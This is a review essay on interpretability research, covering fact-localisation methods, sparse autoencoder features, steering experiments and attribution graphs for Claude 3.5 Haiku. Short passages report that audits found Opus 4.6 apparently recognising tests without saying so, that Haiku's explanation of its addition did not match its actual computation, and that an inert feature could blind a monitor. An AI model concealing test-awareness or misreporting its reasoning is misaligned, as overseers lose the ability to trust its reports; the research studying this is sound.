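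The 94.7% calls for caution because ROME averaged over 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the figure probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the conclusion does not depend on this one score, since Hase and colleagues found much the same with scores for paraphrases and similar subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer when the subject was noisy. Tracing did help with the last of these, which closely resembles causal tracing, but it explained only about 3% more of the variation. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

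### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Hase and colleagues suggest a distinction between tracing, which finds activations that carry information about the fact during a run, and editing, which finds weights that can change the answer. An activation can carry information that came from much earlier layers, so even a correct trace may not identify the best weights to change.

Hase and colleagues also suggest that an edit can override a fact from a layer that does not store it, by adding enough to the residual stream to outweigh what the other layers add. Suppose three layers each add 2 to the score for "Seattle", for a total of 6. An edit that makes a fourth layer add 9 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer, even though that layer added nothing to the score for "Seattle". This explanation is plausible but, as they acknowledge, incomplete. Later layers depend on receiving the right input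 from earlier ones, and it is not obvious why a fact could enter at so many layers.

Makelov and colleagues link rank-one fact edits, such as ROME, to the dormant pathway in their toy network. ROME may therefore sometimes succeed by activating a pathway that the model would not otherwise use.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a behaviour other than factual recall and developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location. In a case where the evidence from editing had looked strong, they found that the best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model for the desired behaviour. They conclude that a successful edit gives little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. A claim about location needs at least a comparison with edits elsewhere, which Meng and colleagues made,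 but only on average.

### Blocking attention

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) responded to this mismatch in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by studying how a model retrieves a fact instead of where it stores one. After "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the model should predict "Apple". Only attention can move information between tokens, so they used a method called attention knockout, in which they stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. Because information can also move in neighbouring layers, they blocked this attention across nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

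Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35–45% in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and then about the subject.

Geva and colleagues converted the subject's activation at this point into word scores, as if it came from the final layer, to see what it contained. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it, excluding common words. Setting ten early MLPs to zero cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. They call this accumulation of subject-related information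 enrichment.

Attention then usually picks out the right attribute. For 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the last token whose highest-scoring word was the model's answer, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs. The answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's activation, so attention did more than copy the most prominent word. In GPT-2 XL, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the attribute in 30.2% of these extractions. Attention weights may therefore store some of the knowledge, contrary to the view that only MLPs store facts.

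The evidence for this account is stronger on how information travels from the subject to the answer than on what the activations contain. Knockout directly shows that the answer depends on attention to the subject. Reading an activation as words is only an approximation, especially in early layers, and a word related to Iron Man is not necessarily the fact that a prompt asks for. The experiments also do not show how the MLPs perform the lookup, that is, which neurons respond to "Beats Music" and how their weights produce "Apple".

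### The lookup inside the MLPs

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates a simple, idealised lookup with a "Michael Jordan" feature whose outgoing weights add facts about him whenever the feature is active. The illustration ignores superposition for clarity. In a real model, superposition would probably leave no single set of weights used only for Jordan.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain factual recall in a real language model neuron by neuron. They chose a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. Five MLP layers taken from the model could do this with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes, but the team mostly failed to work out how the neurons did it. The failure is striking because the task was about as favourable as factual recall gets, since the researchers knew which layers recalled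 the sport and had only a few possible answers to explain.

A model may also use several lookups to recall a fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" by adding together the contributions of several independent mechanisms.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, say the mechanisms of fact storage are still unclear and take the opposite approach, constructing MLPs that hold chosen facts. Olah's hand-built curve detectors had a similar purpose, but he followed an algorithm already read from the network's weights. Building an MLP from scratch can show that a storage method works, but it can't show that trained models use that method.

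### Recall in newer models

The evidence so far comes mainly from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and some of it does not hold for other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the outputs of attention and MLP layers in several model families. In models based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, early attention layers contributed more than MLPs at the last subject token. Someone editing facts in these models would therefore start with the wrong component if they assumed that MLPs always dominate.

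Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied which layers must process a subject for the model to recall a fact about it. They used 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first froze the activation of her name after each layer in turn to find the earliest point where the model still answered "German". Across prompts, this point averaged around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. They then searched for a small set of layers that could process her name and still give the right answer while the skipped layers received activations from a prompt about Bill Gates.

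Most facts needed several layers. The path skipped at least one layer in 78.6% of the Qwen cases but only 33.1% of the Llama cases, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better. In over 80% of cases in both models, the search also found a different path, usually longer and deeper. These alternative paths resemble the backup heads in the IOI circuit. Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may not use them in a normal run, and that the search could have missed others. They propose that an edit succeeds by changing a step that the subject's activation must pass through, wherever the model stores the knowledge. This explanation fits the earlier results, but they did not test it by editing.

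Small changes in wording can also move the traced location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". For the Space Needle, a rewording moved the layer from 18 to 14. These few examples don't establish how often this happens, but they are a concern for any method that edits a single layer, because the edit is meant to hold for every wording.

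The relation between tracing and editing may also depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded. Three methods of locating the fact agreed in both models, so a faulty trace is an unlikely explanation for Dream's low correlation. The study compares layers, as Meng's work does, so LLaDA's high correlation does not contradict Hase's result for individual facts.

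Some researchers now choose layers by trying edits directly, as this study did, while others still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026), an editing method tested on six models, selects the adjacent layers with the largest combined tracing effect. Its edits may work well, but Hase's results suggest that their success would be poor evidence that the selected layers store the facts.

### Dating the case

The observation dates from December 2020, when Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as key-value memories. Four months later, in April 2021, Dai and colleagues reported that raising or lowering the activations of certain neurons in BERT changed how strongly it expressed particular facts. Causal tracing in GPT models followed in February 2022, 14 months after the observation. Both lags are 15 months longer if counted from September 2019, when Petroni and colleagues found that language models can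 complete factual statements, but that finding concerned the models' answers, not their activations.

The component-level account is harder to date. Geva and colleagues traced the route from subject to answer in April 2023, which gives a second lag of 28 months. If the account must also explain how the MLPs perform the lookup, the date remains open.

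## Sparse autoencoder features and their labels

In the studies of agreement, names and facts, researchers started from something a model does and looked for the parts responsible. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they start instead from candidate features extracted from the model's activations, then have to find out what each feature means and whether the model uses it. An SAE can produce millions of features, so for most of them the only evidence is a label that a language model wrote after reading examples.

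### More features than neurons

Researchers adopted SAEs because many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) names superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, as one possible cause.

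Superposition is possible because features can be directions instead of single neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but when n is large, it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features in such directions interfere with one another a little, which does not matter much if only a few are active at once.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

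An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder takes an activation x and calculates how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder gives each feature a direction dᵢ of length 1 and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

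The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term is the sparsity penalty, which penalizes the SAE for using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation perfectly with A at 3 and B at 4, or with C alone at 5. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for A and B and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for C, so the penalty favours using the single feature C.

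The penalty also makes every feature look slightly less active than it should, an effect called shrinkage. Lowering C to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but saves 0.005 on the penalty, so the loss falls to 0.4975.

Training uses only the activations. It takes no account of what they mean or what the rest of the model does with them.

### How a feature gets a label

To label features in bulk, Bricken and colleagues adapted a method from earlier work on neurons. They showed Claude, Anthropic's language model, some text on which a feature was active and asked it to explain the feature. Claude then predicted, from the explanation alone, how active the feature would be on each token of 60 new snippets. The explanation's score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

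A label of this kind is observational, however high its score, because nobody has changed the feature and measured the effect on the model's output. It supports the claim that a feature tends to be active on Arabic text, but not that the model uses the feature to write Arabic.

A label can also misdescribe when a feature is active, just as a curve detector can look like a clock detector if researchers see only its strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled from the whole range of activations. Label scores also depend on the choice of examples. In the paper by Huben and colleagues, labels scored significantly lower on random text than on a mixture of random text and top examples, although SAE features still scored higher than the baselines.

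Human judgement also favoured the features. One of Bricken's co-authors rated samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he could not even guess what the feature or neuron represented, and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

### An Arabic feature

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their main SAE decomposed these neurons' activations into 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the closest match responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

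They intervened on the feature in two ways. Subtracting it from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Fixing it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers made the text match the label. These results are informative because the SAE was trained only on the MLP's activations. If the feature had reflected only a pattern in the data, there would be no reason for it to affect the output as its label suggests.

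Bricken and colleagues say they chose the Arabic feature because it was easy to analyse. For a broader measure, they replaced all of the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's performance. If the model's loss were 3.0 normally and 4.0 without the MLP, it would be 3.21 with the reconstruction. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They caution that not all of the features behind these figures are interpretable, and that explaining the remaining loss may take many more features.

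### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is the easiest case, because each feature acts almost directly on the output. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

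The best-known feature found by Templeton and colleagues is active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began generating claims that it was the bridge.

A feature for errors in code was tested more carefully. It is active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It is also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. Fixing the feature at three times its maximum made the model output a false error message for correct code. Fixing it at minus five times its maximum made the model respond to code with a real bug by giving the output that the corrected code would have produced.

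Another feature tracks functions that add numbers. Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and it correctly answered 2. When they fixed the addition feature at five times its maximum activation, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

These experiments show that the three directions influence the output in ways that fit their labels, which were written without reference to that influence. The addition result is especially good evidence, because the model gave the specific wrong answer implied by the label. Templeton and colleagues call the steering results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. This is harder to accept for the bridge feature, because no ordinary text would push it to ten times its maximum, so the experiment reveals little about what it does at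 normal strength. Setting the code feature to minus five times its maximum comes closer to testing whether the feature is necessary, but that value is also far outside the normal range, and the intervention is much stronger than removing the feature.

The examples are also a small, hand-picked selection from millions of features. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features capture the model's computation. They found features for deception and power-seeking, and steering them changed the model's output. They warn against reading too much into these features, since a model can represent lying without lying itself.

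### Good scores for random networks

A high label score does not by itself show that a feature reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models of many sizes with SAEs trained on versions of those models whose weights had been randomised in several ways. In many settings, the label scores and reconstruction scores were similar for the random and trained networks.

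Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control and reached a more favourable conclusion. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "span". The others were active in seemingly arbitrary contexts, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them.

The two results are probably compatible. A random network still receives real text, and its activations depend on which word it is processing. A feature for the word "file" is easy to label and predict, so it can score well even though the network has learned nothing. A person would see the difference between that feature and one for errors in code, but an automatic score does not reflect it. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend random baselines as a routine check, along with measures of how abstract a feature is.

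Their result therefore weakens claims that rely on average label scores. It does much less to weaken claims about individual cases such as the code feature, which responds to different kinds of error in three programming languages and has matching effects on the output.

### Dictionary size and simple baselines

The list of features also depends on researchers' choices, such as the size of the SAE. Templeton and colleagues found features for rarer concepts in larger SAEs. A larger SAE can also divide existing features into several. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) cites Leask and colleagues (2025) as showing that no set of basic features stays the same across SAE sizes. If so, the number of features found in a model depends partly on the SAE.

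SAEs also did poorly in several practical comparisons. In the AxBench benchmark (2025), simple baselines steered models better than SAE features did. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who found no advantage in using SAE features for probing. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on SAE features, and gave SAE research a lower priority.

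A reasonable defence of SAEs is that these tests cover concepts researchers had already chosen. Anyone who knows what to look for can collect examples and train a probe directly, but an SAE may be more useful for finding features nobody thought to look for. For example, Marks and colleagues read the labels of a classifier's features and removed the irrelevant ones. On this defence, SAE features are still a good source of hypotheses, even if they are not the best available tools for understanding or controlling a model.

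SAEs have also improved. In 2024, Gao and colleagues introduced the TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k most active features for each input. This replaces the sparsity penalty that causes shrinkage. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared the two designs on a toy network that stored 22 known features in eight dimensions. With about four features active at a time, the TopK version recovered all 22, while the version with a penalty recovered 77% on average.

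The same comparison shows that a sparse autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error and still miss most of the true features. When Bal allowed about 13 active features instead of four, the TopK version's error fell by a factor of more than 30, but it recovered only 11% of the true features. A few well-placed directions can reconstruct an eight-dimensional activation, so with about 13 allowed, minimizing the error does little to favor the true features.

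### Steering at more than one strength

Researchers usually test a label by steering one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the strength, steered several features together, and compared the results with those from steering in random directions. They used three small chat models: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and, for some experiments, Llama-3.1-8B.

One Qwen feature is most active when the model writes that, as an AI, it has no feelings. The table shows how often the model gave such a disclaimer when asked questions like "Are you sentient?" Each figure comes from 96 answers. A strength of 500 is about a third of the typical size of the activation.

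| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Strengthening the feature made disclaimers rarer, although it should have produced at least as many if the label described the feature's effect. At +500, the model started to write about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". But most of this text was repetitive, and only 12 of the 96 answers met the researchers' standard for intact text, compared with 89 without steering.

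The result for Gemma is cleaner. Steering a similar feature to −200 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 89% of the answers were intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label names only one of the direction's effects. That seems right, because one could predict from the label that suppressing the feature would reduce disclaimers, but not that the "we" voice would replace them.

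It is unclear how common such cases are. A planned search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent example, because the text had usually already broken down at the steering strengths where the style changed. Standard checks for loops and very short answers would have missed much of this breakdown. In some conditions they flagged no problems even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal. Earlier steering studies that relied on such checks may have counted damaged text as a success.

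Steering several features at once revealed a role that single-feature tests had missed. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features at −500 left instructions for tomato soup or changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three together sometimes produced a recipe with its usual layout but meaningless codes in place of ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount, and none of 360 for other sets of three features. Seven cases are not many, and four came from the soup prompt, but they suggest redundancy like that among the LSTM's short-range number units.

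One way to fix feature labels is to describe what the features do. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who base a feature's description on its effect on the output. They also cite Arad and colleagues, who found that features with a clear meaning on the input side rarely have a clear effect on the output. Similarly, Munigety's ablations in GPT-2 showed that the features most selective for a name were not the most influential. These results suggest that a feature may need two descriptions, one of when it is active and one of what it changes.

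### Features that never fire

Bal also tested whether apparently recovered features have any effect. The true features of his toy network are known, so he could find the SAE direction closest to each one. He counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90, then ablated and steered each match.

In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 recovered features were causally inert, meaning that the matching SAE feature was never active when the true feature was present. In a well-trained one, 2 of 22 were inert. Some of these matches had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1.

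This can happen because a network short of space sometimes stores two features as opposite directions, say (1, 0) for P and (−1, 0) for Q. An SAE feature with direction (1, 0) matches both if the sign is ignored. But when Q is present, the encoder's weighted sum is negative and ReLU sets it to 0. Ablating the SAE feature then has no effect on Q, because the SAE feature's activation is already 0. Steering still works because subtracting (1, 0) adds Q. In five pairs of this kind, Bal found features that could be steered with high precision through an SAE feature whose ablation had no effect.

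This clearly shows that steering with an SAE feature can succeed even if the feature is not active when the concept is present. A monitor that relied on the SAE feature for Q would never raise an alarm. Much of the problem comes from ignoring the sign, though. A label written from strongly activating text could not be wrong in quite this way, because the feature must be active on that text.

The evidence from a real model is limited. Bal looked for 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2 small and recovered only seven, one of which was inert. A few SAE features were also the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which is a reason not to rely on the closest match to identify a concept's feature.

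### The same feature from another training run

If a feature belongs to the model, training a second SAE from a different random starting point should find it again. Bricken and colleagues found similar Arabic features even in two separately trained transformers, and the features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. But correlated activations don't show that removing each feature from its transformer would have the same effect.

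Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs per setting and paired each sampled feature with its closest counterpart in each of the other four. He then ablated the two features separately and compared how the encoder's output changed:

output error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²

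A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A second change half as large as the first and in the same direction would only just pass, since 0.5² = 0.25.

| Encoder and layer | Features in each SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 11.9% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 40.5% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 3,072 | 69.9% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41.3% |

Each row covers 2,560 pairs. Li used the setting in the second row to develop the test and the other three to evaluate it. Across all four, at most one pair passed in any comparison with SAEs that had random directions or were trained on random data. The agreement between trained SAEs is therefore real, but in three of the four settings most ablations did not carry over. Closely matching encoder and decoder directions did not guarantee a pass either, since 208 of the 512 such pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2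 failed.

Halving the dictionary raised the pass rate from 40.5% to 69.9%, which fits the concern that larger dictionaries divide features more arbitrarily. Whether language models would give similar figures is an open question. For now, a claim that a model has a certain feature is safer if a second SAE has found a feature with the same effect.

### Describing activations in sentences

A label describes one feature, and understanding an activation may require hundreds of them. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, describe the whole activation in ordinary sentences. Munigety explains that the method uses two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains them together to minimise

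loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

This loss is the reconstruction error of an SAE, with a text description in place of the list of active features. If h is (3, 4) and the reconstructor returns (2.5, 4), the loss is 0.25. The formula does not reward descriptions for being readable or true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found them readable and informative for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

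In the largest models, the reconstructions explained between 60% and 80% of the variance in the activations. At 70%, the average squared error is 30% of the variance. This range includes the minimum of 65% that Templeton and colleagues reported for their SAEs, but the models differ and the figures are not directly comparable.

The verbalizer's descriptions also include demonstrably false claims about the input text, and further training does not make them rarer. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about details, so a description might correctly place a scene in a courtroom but get the defendant's name wrong. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear only once. These patterns help a reader decide which claims to trust, but they don't show whether any particular claim is true.

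The accuracy of the descriptions matters because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them in audits of Opus 4.6 before its release, and found signs that the model recognised it was being tested without saying so. Munigety points out that a concept's presence in a description does not show that the rest of the model uses it. Low reconstruction error can't show this either, because it measures how well the text preserves the activation, not what the activation does.

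The reconstructor allows a more direct test. A researcher could delete the sentence about being tested, convert the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's own activation. If the model then behaved as it does when it has no reason to suspect a test, that would be some evidence that what the sentence describes affects the model's behavior. This would still be a form of steering, with the same limits as the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the researcher would also need to delete an unrelated sentence as a control.

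### Dating the case

Bricken and colleagues published the observation and the interventions together in October 2023, so the first lag is zero. Dating the observation from Huben and colleagues' preprint, posted a month earlier, would lengthen that lag by at most a month. The component-level account followed in March 2024, when Marks and colleagues connected SAE features into a circuit for subject–verb agreement, making the second lag five months.

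These dates apply to SAE features in general, and few individual features have reached the last stage. Templeton and colleagues published the Golden Gate Bridge feature together with the results of steering it in May 2024, but they did not trace the components that compute the feature.

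## Tracing computations in Claude models

In March 2025, ten months after the Golden Gate Bridge experiments, Anthropic published two papers on how features combine to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method that builds a more interpretable copy of a model, maps how the copy's parts affect one another on a single prompt, and then tests the map on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's small production model at the time.

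### From autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE breaks down an activation at one point in a model but does not show how the next MLP transforms it. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output using a small number of active features. Researchers can then calculate how one feature affects another without interpreting the neurons in between.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

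ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the weights from those features to the output at layer ℓ. As with an SAE, training penalises both inaccurate predictions and the use of many features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

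The cross-layer design shortens the maps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps made only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The shorter map is easier to follow, but it can hide real steps. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other. The shorter map does not show this interaction.

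### The replacement model

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer research model and found that its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. This figure does not apply to Haiku, and it excludes the easiest cases because they used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

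The copy disagrees with the original model half the time, which makes it a poor guide to any particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors used to rescale activations at their values from the original run. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

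Freezing these parts makes the effect of one feature on another linear. In an attribution graph, the nodes are active features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and the edge from a source feature to a target is

edge = source activation × virtual weight

The virtual weight adds up every direct route from the source to the target, including routes through the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a target feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error term contributes −0.7, the target's total input is 2.5. If the target's threshold is 1, this input is enough to activate it. Without the Texas feature, the input would be 0.5 and the target would be inactive.

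Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges, scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1, and sum each node's influence on the output over all paths. If the Texas feature supplies 0.5 of the input to the "Austin" feature, which supplies 0.6 of the input to the output node, that path contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A direct edge of 0.1 from the Texas feature to the output node would bring the feature's total influence to 0.4. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

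### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. This group and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct positive edges from Dallas to Austin.

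Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

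For the most specific test, they made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found features for California where the first graph had features for Texas. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that are not US states also worked in some cases, but needed stronger interventions.

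The swap shows that the features for the state can determine which capital Haiku names. It is weaker evidence about how they do so, because the California features might promote "Sacramento" directly instead of acting through the later steps in the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues report direct connections of this kind from the Texas features to "Austin".

### Does the graph describe Haiku?

An attribution graph can describe the replacement model accurately but the original model poorly. It is accurate for the local replacement model largely because the edges into a feature add up to that feature's input. For that model, the graph omits what the researchers pruned and what the error terms contain. Only interventions on Haiku itself can test whether it works the same way, and some interventions are more informative than others.

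Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. In these experiments, Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed, as well as the MLP outputs in the layers where they intervene. Inhibiting A lowers B almost automatically, because the test uses the same weights that defined the edge between them. The changes in C and in the predicted word are the real test. In the Dallas case, the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is therefore better evidence than the weakening of the Texas features. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on Haiku's output. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

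For the addition problem 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the approximate size but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. When asked how it had found the sum, Haiku described carrying the one, which is not what the graph shows.

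Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. For the 18-layer model, they made the same change in the original model and its local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single step in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of steps.

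Some of the researchers' choices make a positive result easier to obtain. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero did not change the answer. They usually intervened on whole groups of features and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams could reproduce, so they have no equivalent of the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit.

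### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the newline token, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point made Haiku write a different line, ending in "habit". The suppression also changed the wording earlier in the line, which suggests that the planned word influences the words leading up to it. The same kind of intervention at other tokens did not change the final word. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. One of the published examples for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the meaning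 at least as much as the exact word.

The suppression experiment is better evidence of planning than the injection experiment, because it acts on a word the model had selected without intervention. Injecting a word shows that Haiku can write a line leading to a given word, but not that it normally selects one in advance. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Haiku did no planning in the other poems or the transcoder missed the features.

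### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small part of the mechanism.

The most serious gap in the graphs is that they show what information attention heads move but not why the heads attend where they do. Given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the heads attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could explain this case. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that Haiku chose B because B was correct, but not how it had identified the right date.

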